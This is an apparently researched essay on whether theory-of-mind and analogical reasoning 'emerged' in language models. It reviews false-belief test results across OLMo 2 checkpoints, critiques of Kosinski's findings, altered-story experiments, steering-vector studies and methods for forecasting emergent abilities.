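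Accuracy on the two location questions rose earlier, and to a higher level, than accuracy on the false-belief test. This is consistent with a model having to track objects before it can track beliefs about them, but it could also happen because models learn easier questions first.

The model was less reliable about people. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and leaves, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The model usually identified the person who had moved the object, here Marta, but it also tended to name her as the person who had first put the wine in the garage. This bias lasted throughout pre-training, and it remained at the last checkpoint when both questions used the verb "put".

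The model also got Marta's belief wrong. She moved the wine herself, so she knows it is in the fridge. But when a passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the...", the model on average gave the garage a higher probability than the fridge. It also favored the garage in stories where David had a false belief, as if Marta shared it. The estimated effect of the word "thinks" was more than twice as large as the effect of David's knowledge.

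These errors make it less likely that the model inferred David's belief from the events. To do that, it would have to track who put the wine where and who was present, and that information should also have given it the right answer about Marta.

### Better on false beliefs, worse on true ones

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report accuracy for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training. The first four rows below are their results, each based on 48 passages, and the last three are averages of those rows.

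| Passages | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue ("goes to get") | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, explicit cue ("thinks") | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, implicit cue | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, explicit cue | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| All false-belief passages | 27% | 30% | 74% | 91% |
| All true-belief passages | 76% | 84% | 54% | 55% |
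| All passages | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy on the false-belief passages rises from 30% to 74%, but accuracy on the true-belief passages falls by 30 points, so overall accuracy rises by only 7 points. All-or-nothing scoring can't have caused the jump in false-belief accuracy, because each answer is scored separately. The jump comes mostly from a growing tendency to name the object's original place, not from better tracking of beliefs. Kosinski's February 2023 tests had no true-belief controls, so their scores could not be used to tell these two explanations apart.

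The trade-off is clearest in the 13-billion-parameter model. With an explicit cue ("thinks"), it got 45 of the 48 false-belief passages right but only 9 of the 48 true-belief ones. It named the original place in 94% of the stories where the character had missed the move, and in 81% of those where the character had watched it. With an implicit cue ("goes to get"), those figures fell to 54% and 10%. What the character had seen therefore changed the rate by 44 percentage points with the implicit cue, but by only 13 with the explicit one.

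A learned link between "thinks" and error would explain both the 94% and the 19%. A speaker who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually either doesn't know whether Bo went or knows that he didn't, since "Alex knows" would fit better if the speaker knew Bo had gone. A model that reads enough such sentences could learn that whatever follows "thinks" is often false. In a story with only two possible locations, this would make the model favor the original location over the real one, which is right if the character missed the move but wrong if she saw it.

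Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's log-odds with an implicit cue are 0 for a false-belief passage and −3 for its true-belief control, and that the explicit cue "thinks" adds 4 to both, making them +4 and +1. The false-belief answer becomes clearly right, and the true-belief answer changes from right to wrong. The difference between the two versions is still 3, so the model is as sensitive as before to what the character saw. A larger difference in the model's probabilities could therefore underlie the small 13-point difference in its answers.

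Trott and colleagues (2026) found that people also named the original place more often when the sentence contained "thinks". The effect in people was about as large as the median for the 41 models, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. But people were much more sensitive than any model to what the character had seen, so the verb misled them less often.

In the same study, the base version of the 13-billion-parameter model was about 74% accurate, ten points above the overall figure in the table. That version had been through mid-training, a shorter stage with more specialized text, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear effect of that stage. They also calculated word probabilities differently, so that the start of a longer word would not count as the location. It is unclear whether this explains the gap.

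The trade-off is clearer when answers are scored in pairs. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) counts a false-belief answer as correct only if the model also passes the matching true-belief version. Under that rule, the 13-billion-parameter model would pass between 13% and 19% of the explicit pairs and between 44% and 54% of the implicit ones, depending on how often it fails both versions of the same pair.

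### Adding and subtracting "think"

The accuracy figures show only that errors are correlated with the verb. To test whether the verb causes them, Kouwenhoven and colleagues changed the internal activity of an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it pairs of passages that differed only in the final sentence, which had either an explicit or an implicit cue. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next, at the last token of each passage. They subtracted the implicit version's activations from the explicit version's and called the result a "think" vector.

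They added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed a passage from a story they had left out when calculating the vector. The method worked best in layers 10 to 12. These were the effects on accuracy:

| Passages | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit cue | rose | fell |
| False belief, explicit cue | fell | fell |
| True belief, implicit cue | fell | rose |
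| True belief, explicit cue | little change | rose |

Most of these results fit the idea that the vector pushes the model toward the original place. The exception is that adding the vector to explicit false-belief passages lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that accuracy on those passages was already near its maximum and that a redundant signal disrupted the model.

The experiment shows that the kind of sentence affects the model's answers, but not that the word "thinks" is responsible. "Ed thinks the keys are in the..." and "Ed goes to get the keys from the..." also differ in preposition, and one describes a state while the other describes an action. "Ed knows the keys are in the..." would be a better comparison, because it changes only the verb. If "knows" did not push the model toward the original place, there would be much stronger evidence that "thinks" does.

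In a simple enough story, what a character saw can outweigh any link a model makes between the verb "thinks" and error. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used much shorter stories, in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben then paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model completes "Carol thinks the cup is...". Her belief is false if she saw only Anna and true if she saw only Ben. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well in both cases.

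### What does each stage of post-training add?

OLMo 2's developers also published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. Direct preference optimization then makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

Rivière and colleagues found that these stages hardly changed the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on passages with an explicit cue. The clear gain, on false-belief passages with an implicit cue, came from the first two stages. The researchers consider these passages the best test of belief tracking, since neither the object's real location nor the word "thinks" points to the right answer.

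Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that the first two stages improved OLMo 2's false-belief accuracy, mainly in the smaller models. True-belief accuracy mostly stayed the same but fell markedly in the 32-billion-parameter model, which Rivière and colleagues did not test. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this model had learned the general structure of false-belief stories and applied it even when the character had seen the move.

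Across all 17 models, instruction-tuned versions did better overall than base models and had less trouble with implicit false-belief passages. Versions trained for reasoning also did better overall, but they had more trouble with implicit false-belief passages and lower accuracy on true-belief ones. This is a poor test of reasoning models, though, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations directly after the passage, so the models had no chance to write out any reasoning. Only two of the model families included reasoning versions.

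By contrast, Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of instruction tuning on overall accuracy in their 41 models. Tuning could still have improved performance on one type of passage. Implicit false-belief passages make up a quarter of the test, so a 20-point gain on them raises overall accuracy by only 5 points, and an equal loss on one type of true-belief passage cancels it. Their regression also treated base and tuned versions as separate models instead of comparing each tuned model with its own base, so large differences between families could have hidden a modest effect.

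Instruction tuning seems to make more difference on a harder task. Steele and colleagues asked models to complete sentences such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is...", where Anna knows that Ben is wrong. A base model with 7 billion parameters tended to give the cup's real color, and accuracy changed sharply with instruction tuning. But results also changed when the prompt included worked examples or other help. Steele and colleagues conclude that the apparent boundary between success and failure partly reflects how well a prompt brings out an ability the model already has.

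The OLMo 2 results make it plausible that post-training raised some of the GPT models' false-belief scores without any increase in model size. But the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 94% on explicit false-belief passages before any post-training.

### Is the late change abrupt?

The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy crossed chance in two conditions toward the end of the first stage. According to a chart caption in Rivière and colleagues' paper, it suddenly rose above chance on implicit false-belief passages and suddenly fell below chance on explicit true-belief passages. The main text seems to contradict this by describing the model as systematically below chance on implicit false-belief passages, but that description is based on an average of 29.5% over all the sampled checkpoints. According to a note in the paper, the last sampled checkpoint scored slightly above chance, which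 agrees with the 54% that Kouwenhoven and colleagues found.

A single gradual shift toward the original place could produce both crossings. If the log-odds of the original place rose slowly from just below zero to just above it on both kinds of passage, accuracy would climb quickly on the implicit false-belief passages and fall quickly on the explicit true-belief ones.

The scoring is probably not the whole explanation. Rivière and colleagues also plot the log-odds in their appendix and describe "sudden shifts" in them toward the end of the first stage. This continuous measure therefore changed too, apparently faster than it had earlier in training.

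But their checkpoints are too far apart at that point to show how fast it changed. With logarithmic spacing, the gaps grow as training goes on. If each checkpoint came after twice as many tokens as the one before, the last gap would cover 2.5 of the model's 5 trillion tokens. A change spread over that half of training would look like a single step. The study's spacing may be finer, but the latest gaps will still be the longest.

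Kouwenhoven and colleagues spaced their 50 checkpoints evenly, about one every 100 billion tokens for this model. However, they plot accuracy instead of log-odds, and in most of these charts they count a passage as correct only if the model answers both its explicit and implicit versions correctly. By the end of pre-training, the 7-billion-parameter model got 56% of the explicit false-belief passages right, but its score under this rule could not exceed the 4% it got on the implicit ones. When the team tested every available checkpoint of that model, scores also varied considerably from one to the next, so a crossing between two neighboring checkpoints may not last.

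Claims of a sudden change with model size have a similar weakness. Steele and colleagues write that success on the painted-cup stories "emerges sharply between 3B and 7B", meaning 3 and 7 billion parameters. They tested no sizes in between, and they show the change within one family only for Qwen2.5. The smaller Qwen2.5 model already had an average accuracy of 87%. It counted as a failure because its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on whether Carol had seen the first or the second painter. That works out to roughly 73% in the worse case and nearly 100% in the better one, while guessing between the two colors would give 50%. The smaller model was therefore partly successful, and the sharp boundary depends on where the researchers set the standard for success.

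A researcher could make the missing measurement for OLMo 2 without new training, by calculating the 13-billion-parameter model's log-odds at evenly spaced checkpoints through the second half of the first stage. Subtracting the log-odds on each true-belief control from those on its false-belief version would remove any general shift toward the original place. These differences would show whether the model's sensitivity to what the character saw also changed late in training and, if so, whether the change took 100 billion tokens or more than a trillion.

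## Does a rising false-belief score mean that belief reasoning emerged?

A real jump in false-belief scores can reflect something other than better belief reasoning, such as OLMo 2's growing tendency to name the object's original place. Critics tested for a similar problem in the GPT models by altering Kosinski's stories so that a familiar plot no longer led to a false belief.

### Small changes to familiar stories

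In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered Kosinski's two example stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best model in the February preprint. In one version, the bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" is made of transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should not mislead her. The model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of..." with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%.

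In a version of the cat story, Mark moves the cat from the basket to the box and leaves, and later both men come back. Mark should think the cat is in the box, since he put it there, but the model gave "basket" a probability of 99% after "Mark thinks that the cat is in the...".

Ullman reports eight alterations. In each, the wrong answer is the one that would have been right in the original story.

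| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer, belief named | Belief not named |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
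| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, not John | 99% | 54% |

In every row, the wrong answer was more probable when the prompt named the belief. With the transparent bag, the model switched to the right answer, "popcorn", when the prompt was about what Sam loves eating. OLMo 2 made a similar error with the word "thinks". Some of these failures may therefore come from a learned link between belief verbs and mistakes.

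Answers to single prompts are also sensitive to small formatting changes. Ullman first reported that the model got both transparent-bag prompts wrong, but later traced the second error to an extra space before one sentence. The space raised the probability of the wrong answer, "chocolate", from 36% to 53%. If an extra space can reverse an answer, a single success or failure is weak evidence of whether a model can reason about beliefs.

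Ullman did not list every variation he tried, so his results show that the failures exist but not how common they are. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, ran a larger test, with 15 models and six sets of tasks. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) One set contained Kosinski's 40 stories and altered versions of them, modeled on Ullman's. These are the results for questions about beliefs in the unexpected-transfer stories:

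| Type of story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Kosinski's original false-belief stories | lower than GPT-4 | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | lower than GPT-4 | 83.3% |
| The question is about another person in the story | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

As scores on the original stories rose, scores on three of the four alterations fell. A growing tendency to name the object's original location would produce both changes. Text-davinci-002 may have named the real location more often than GPT-4 without understanding transparency any better.

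That tendency can't fully explain GPT-4's answers, though. When someone had told the character about the move, GPT-4 usually gave the real location. Its answers reflected what the character had heard but not what the character could see.

The percentages for the altered types are based on about 13 stories each, on average, but a fall from two-thirds to zero is hard to explain by chance. GPT-4 may not always have chosen the original place when it scored zero. Shapira and colleagues note that chat models sometimes answered the multiple-choice questions with "both" or "none of the above".

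GPT-4 also did badly on a test about faux pas, in which a speaker says something awkward without realizing it. In one example, a guest tells her hosts that she dislikes apple pie when they have just baked one. GPT-4 scored 27%, lower than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

Shapira and colleagues think the models rely on shortcuts, and they suggest where some of these come from. People rarely write down the obvious, and a story about a character who correctly believes what she sees is boring, so a model trained on human text may expect a surprising turn. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that no longer matters.

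### How much should a failure count?

Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It scores above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorized answers rather than learning to multiply. Shapira and colleagues go further, saying that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

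The multiplication example works because the failed question requires only the skill being tested. Kosinski objects that a story about a transparent bag also requires knowledge of transparency. A study by Pi and colleagues (2025), described in *Understanding Large Language Models*, supports his objection. They traced many of the errors that models make on Ullman's stories to gaps in knowledge about the world. When they spelled out what a change to a story implied, many of the errors disappeared.

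On this reading, a model can infer that someone who sees popcorn believes there is popcorn, but may not infer that someone looking at a transparent bag sees popcorn. But the added explanation could also have made the answer easy to guess. Shapira and colleagues raise this worry about prompts that help a model too much, which they compare to the hints that Clever Hans received.

Missing knowledge about materials doesn't explain the errors about Mark, who put the cat in the box himself. The wording might explain some of them, because the story ends by saying that the two men "don't know what happened in the room when they were away", which a reader could take to mean that Mark has missed something too. Ullman did not test people on his altered stories, so we don't know how often they would make the same mistake.

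*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a more general version of Kosinski's position. It examines two common arguments that language models lack mental states. One points to failures of generalization, as Ullman does, and the other to how the models were made. It concludes that neither settles the matter, because critics who use them tend to assume what they need to prove. For example, a critic who takes uneven performance as proof that a model has no theory of mind has assumed that theory of mind cannot be uneven.

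That is a fair reply to anyone who claims the models have no such ability. But it doesn't make the original scores a good measure of how much ability emerged. If GPT-4 gets 97.5% on one kind of transfer story and 0% on another that differs by a few words, a chart of only the first kind greatly overstates what it can do.

### If a machine passes, is the test still valid for children?

In the 2023 preprint, Kosinski argued that either the standard tests are valid and models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must reconsider tests they have used on children for decades. He preferred to accept the tests. He later added true-belief controls, which made the tests harder to pass by a shortcut but left the same two options.

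Ullman argues that we can accept a false-belief test as good evidence about children and still consider it poor evidence about machines. In his view, when we judge what is going on in someone's mind, we also consider what kind of process produced the behavior. It would be rude to ignore a person who told us to have a nice day, but we can ignore a recorded voice that says the same words. Children receive far less language than a model does, and we have reason to think they are built differently.

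Hu, Ullman and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on an animal's or child's forehead. If the subject looks in a mirror and touches its own forehead, psychologists conclude that it recognizes itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would have to conclude that it recognizes itself or that the test is useless for children.

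The robot example shows that the dilemma's two options aren't the only ones, but it doesn't show that language models resemble the robot. We know how the robot passes because the engineer wrote its rule, while how GPT-4 passes is still in question.

Part of the dilemma can be tested. If people pass the tests by using patterns in language, a model's word probabilities should account for their answers. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* argues that if what the character knows still helps to predict people's answers after controlling for those probabilities, people must be using something more than word patterns. Trott and colleagues ran this comparison with GPT-3, and according to Hu and colleagues, the model did not match or explain human behavior well. This is evidence against the idea that people pass by using word patterns alone, though a better language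 model might capture patterns that GPT-3 missed.

Pang and colleagues take a position close to Ullman's in a 2025 letter to PNAS. They start from Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal psychology that prefers explanations that appeal to simpler mental faculties. They grant that the rule may be unjustified, but think it is also a mistake to overlook what learned associations can do. Since both the training text and the human feedback come from people who have theory of mind, a model could pass false-belief tests by recognizing patterns. They say this does not rule out genuine theory of mind.

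Besides the transparent-container test, they propose tasks with radically different patterns from published ones, not just new names and objects. They also suggest trying to improve older models without retraining them. They argue that a large gain would show that patterns in the training data explain the scores. But it could equally show that the older model already had the ability and only needed a better prompt. Kosinski does not seem to have published a reply.

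### The same answers or the same computation?

Much of this disagreement turns on the distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between matching people's answers and matching the computation behind them. They describe theory of mind as a mapping from an observed action A to a mental state M. A person computes the mapping f and a model computes f′:

M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A)

The answers match if M = M′, and the computations match if f = f′. Most of the positive findings concern answers, while critics use altered stories to argue that the computation differs. Both can be right, because the answers can match even when the computations differ.

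To show that humanlike answers emerged, a researcher would have to show that later models answer as people do on false-belief stories, true-belief controls and altered versions of the stories. To show that they emerged suddenly, the researcher would also have to show that models improved on all these stories within a small range of model size or training.

To show that belief reasoning emerged in a model, researchers need evidence about how the model gets its answers. The score alone isn't enough, because it might jump when the model has only learned a shortcut. It might also stay level when belief reasoning does emerge, if the model replaces a shortcut with a general method and both give the right answers on the test.

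Some researchers mean something more specific by theory of mind. The classical view is that people have a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and use it to infer someone's beliefs from her actions. Other psychologists think people use their own minds to simulate the other person's decision, or read mental states fairly directly from what they observe. As long as psychologists disagree about how people do it, nobody can say exactly which computation a model would have to acquire.

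Programs can get similar results through different computations. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes two programs for a negotiation game called Coloured Trails. One reasons explicitly about what its opponent believes. The other learned from records of human games and only approximates their statistics, yet it plays about as well, so their results alone would not show which program reasons about beliefs.

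### Do newer models still fail?

On harder stories, some models do as well as adults. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote new questions about nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. Although the study is recent, the models are older. GPT-4 reached the adult level overall, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. With six levels of nesting, GPT-4 did better than the adults.

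GPT-4's lead over people at six levels is impressive, but it may also mean that the model does the task in a different way, since following six nested clauses puts a heavy load on a person's memory.

Newer reasoning models appear to be more robust on theory of mind tasks. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) attributes their gains to this greater robustness in finding the correct solution rather than to fundamentally new forms of reasoning about minds. If that is right, earlier models may already have had the ability behind the higher scores but used it unreliably, and rising scores would reflect more consistent use.

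It is unclear how often the leading models of 2026 still fail Ullman's own stories. Even a perfect score would now be hard to interpret, because the stories have been public since 2023. Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of variations because developers could train a model on it. Hu and colleagues call the problem "training away", where a company keeps updating its model on new test items and the model looks more sophisticated while its underlying computation stays the same.

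Games avoid some of these problems because the player has to predict an opponent who reacts. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play two games against computer opponents in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, and the computer is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The computer took account of what the player was likely to expect, so a good player had to think about how its own choices would influence the employer.

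GPT-5 averaged 26.6 points per round, which was not significantly different from people's scores. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5, DeepSeek 18.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 14.2, all well below people's scores. When the researchers told these three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, the averages rose to 27.8, 25.1 and 22.4.

However, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, although both models earned far more than before. Across the groups, players who switched more often between working and shirking also tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making the models less predictable. Here too, a score rose without a matching improvement in the skill it was supposed to measure.

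The second game was rock-paper-scissors against opponents at three levels of sophistication. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent and did better than people. But people had at most three seconds per choice, while GPT-5 could work through the problem before answering.

Sohail and colleagues fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the players' choices to identify their strategies. Some models learn which choices are rewarded, while others also represent what the opponent expects. In the inspection game, a model that represents the opponent's expectations best fit people's choices. This method gives more evidence about the computation than a total score does, because it uses the whole sequence of choices. However, it compares only the strategies that the researchers thought of, and it infers them from behavior.

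### Beliefs inside the model

More direct evidence would come from a model's internal activity. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Jamali and colleagues gave language models stories that neuroscientists had designed for recording single neurons in people. The models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text, contained information about whether a belief was true or false, and this information was related to the models' answers. Hu and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence that representations relevant to theory of mind emerge in language models.

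Finding belief information in a model's embeddings is only suggestive evidence of belief reasoning, because the model may not use that information to work out what a character thinks. True-belief and false-belief stories also differ in their events, so a researcher who can tell them apart from the embeddings may be detecting whether someone left before or after the object moved. To show that the model uses a representation of belief, researchers would have to change that representation and see whether the predicted belief changes while the answer about the object's real location stays the same.

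Kouwenhoven and colleagues' experiment with a "think" vector doesn't meet this standard, because the vector captures a difference in the wording of the final sentence, not in what the character had seen.

Neither result shows when such representations form. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used a finished, instruction-tuned model, and the belief information found in a model's embeddings could have built up slowly or appeared late in training. Researchers could use OLMo 2's checkpoints to look for this information at each stage and compare its growth with that of the false-belief score.

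## What does the case show about other claims of spontaneous emergence?

"Emergent" can mean that an ability was unintended, that it appeared suddenly, or that nobody could have predicted it. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a high score on a psychological test is not enough to establish any of them.

To show that an ability is a by-product, researchers need to know what text developers used and why they chose it, not just the training objective. A developer who adds mathematics textbooks to the training text to raise a model's test scores is deliberately training it in mathematics, even if the model still only learns to predict the next word.

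Researchers need closely spaced models or checkpoints, a continuous measure and controls for shortcuts to show that an ability emerged suddenly. They also need several training runs, because a jump in one run may depend on its random seed.

A claim that an ability was unpredictable requires an earlier forecast that turned out wrong. Surprise is weaker evidence, since people are often surprised by things they never tried to predict. For theory of mind, the nearest thing to a failed forecast came in 2022, when Sap and colleagues doubted that scale alone would bring models up to the human level. But they gave no numbers or dates and were writing about other tests. On one of those tests, ToMi, even GPT-4 later did no better than GPT-3.

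### Analogies in a model with no practice

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested text-davinci-003, the model that scored 93% in Kosinski's first preprint. The paper uses "emergent" to mean that the model could solve problems without direct training on them. Its main test, the Digit Matrices, is a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test. The solver must work out the rules behind a grid of digits and fill in the last cell. If the rows are 3 5 7, 1 3 5 and 5 7 _, the answer is 9.

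The model did better than 40 students. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times theirs when it had to write the answer, and 6.27 times theirs when it chose from a list. It also did better than 57 students on letter strings, which are puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" (The answer is i j k m.) Students were clearly better than the model at judging which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third.

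Webb and colleagues invented the Digit Matrices, so the model can't have memorized them. This makes their evidence that the ability arose as a by-product somewhat stronger than Kosinski's, since his new stories kept the classic plots. But OpenAI could still have trained the model on number patterns. Webb and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 and the two base models missing from Kosinski's study, davinci and code-davinci-002. These earlier versions did well on some of the tasks, and Webb and colleagues suggest that several factors contributed to text-davinci-003's ability. They tested too few versions to show a sudden jump, though their argument doesn't depend on one.

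As with theory of mind, critics altered the problems. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response: Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used larger gaps between letters and an artificial alphabet. GPT-3 did badly on most of these puzzles, while people still did well. Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that many of their original problems were also unlike anything common on the internet.

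Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic test, with several hundred people and three GPT models. For the Digit Matrices, they either moved the blank to a random cell or replaced the digits with symbols. (They left out problems that depend on numerical order from the symbol version.) By then, OpenAI had retired text-davinci-003, so they could only test later models on these grids:

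| Version of the grid | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the last cell blank | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| A random cell blank | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

The symbols made almost no difference, but moving the blank lowered both models' scores by about 33 points. Perhaps this is because a model can fill in the last cell by continuing the text, but to fill in an earlier cell it has to use digits that come after the gap.

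The letter-string results were similar. Averaged over the normal alphabet, reordered alphabets and sets of symbols, people got 75% of the simplest puzzles right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People also did badly on the hardest puzzles, getting 26% right. In the story task, GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 cases when the right story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

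The defense of the models also resembles Kosinski's. He said that a story about a transparent bag tests knowledge of transparency as well as of beliefs. Webb and colleagues said that a shuffled alphabet tests counting, because the solver has to convert letters into positions. They gave puzzles with a shuffled alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, and it matched or beat people on several kinds. Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting, since a solver only needs to know which letter comes next. In their earlier, separate check, GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly.

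The evidence of fragility is better here than in Ullman's study of false-belief stories, because Lewis and Mitchell also gave the altered problems to people, who did no worse when the blank was moved. But GPT-4 also failed less completely here. It scored 0% on false-belief stories with transparent containers and 48% on the altered grids, which is far above what guessing would achieve because the solver has to write the answer. These results are for models from 2022 and 2023, and Lewis and Mitchell did not test reasoning models.

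### Biases that appeared and then disappeared

Kosinski was also an author of a study about errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave language models the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The researchers also used semantic illusions, questions with a false assumption that people tend to miss, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. (It was Noah.)

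GPT-3 made the same kinds of errors as people, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them. The title of a later version of the paper, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), continues "and Disappeared in GPT-4". *CogGym* (2026) cites the journal version with "disappeared in ChatGPT" instead. The abstract of the 2023 version already named both models, so the new title only corrects the date of the change. In the theory-of-mind case, the apparent date of emergence moved because Kosinski changed the test.

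The biases are probably a by-product, since OpenAI had no reason to train GPT-3 to make these mistakes. GPT-3 could have picked them up from people who make them in writing. Their disappearance in ChatGPT may have been deliberate, since OpenAI had good reason to make it more accurate, and explanations of the bat-and-ball problem are common online. A trait that emerged without anyone intending it can therefore be removed on purpose.

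A rise and fall in errors also doesn't require any sudden change. To make the intuitive error, a model has to understand the question well enough to see the tempting answer, but not well enough to reject it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four successive models improve at both steps:

| Model | Questions it understands | Share of those it works through properly | Intuitive errors | Right answers |
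|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Q | 40% | 10% | 36% | 4% |
| R | 70% | 40% | 42% | 28% |
| S | 100% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Both skills only improve, but the bias seems to emerge in model Q and disappear in model S. A test that counted only intuitive errors would make P and S look the same. False-belief scores can mislead in a similar way without true-belief controls.

Hagendorff and colleagues also write that psychological tests can reveal "otherwise unknown emergent traits", which is a good reason to use such tests. But a trait may be unknown only because nobody has looked for it, and in that case finding it isn't evidence that forecasting failed.

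### Are any transitions real?

The clearest examples of abrupt change come from small networks that researchers train themselves. Hong and Hong review work on "grokking" in which networks learn modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A network first memorizes its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right.

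Grokking avoids most of the difficulties with the GPT series. Researchers choose all the training data and can save as many checkpoints as they like, and the network's success on problems held back from training shows that it has learned more than the examples. The sudden change also has a theoretical explanation. In a mathematical model of a simple network, memorizing the examples and learning the rule are two competing stable states, and training can switch the network abruptly from one to the other.

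Even so, Hong and Hong describe another study in which the internal mechanism for the general solution developed gradually while accuracy stayed flat, before a real and abrupt change in performance. A sudden change in false-belief performance could also follow gradual internal development.

Havlík argues more broadly that emergence in neural networks is genuine and that arguments about metrics miss the point. In his view, abilities arise from the interaction of many simple units and belong to the network as a whole, as in other complex systems. He notes that networks are highly sensitive to their starting conditions. In one study, changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the result as much as starting with a new set of random weights.

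This sensitivity explains why the outcome of a single training run is hard to predict. It doesn't show that abilities in general are unpredictable, because averages can be predictable even when individual cases are not. Zhao and colleagues' repeated training runs fit this pattern.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If no existing model has an ability, researchers have no trend to extend to predict when it will appear. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) describe another way to predict this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, called fine-tuning, and found that these models began to improve at an earlier stage than models that had only seen a few examples in a prompt. Using more fine-tuning data made the improvement begin even earlier. They measured this shift for several amounts of data and extended the pattern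 down to almost none, so they could estimate when a model without fine-tuning would start to improve.

They describe performance on a task as

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on its original training text, B is the score from guessing, and A is how steeply performance rises once it starts. Until the loss falls to E, performance stays at B. Fine-tuning on D examples changes the threshold to

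E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants that the researchers fit to the results.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. Using only checkpoints of the version with 3 billion parameters, they predicted the loss at which the family would begin to improve on each of four benchmarks, and then checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. All four were accurate to within 0.1 units of loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method would work:

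| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

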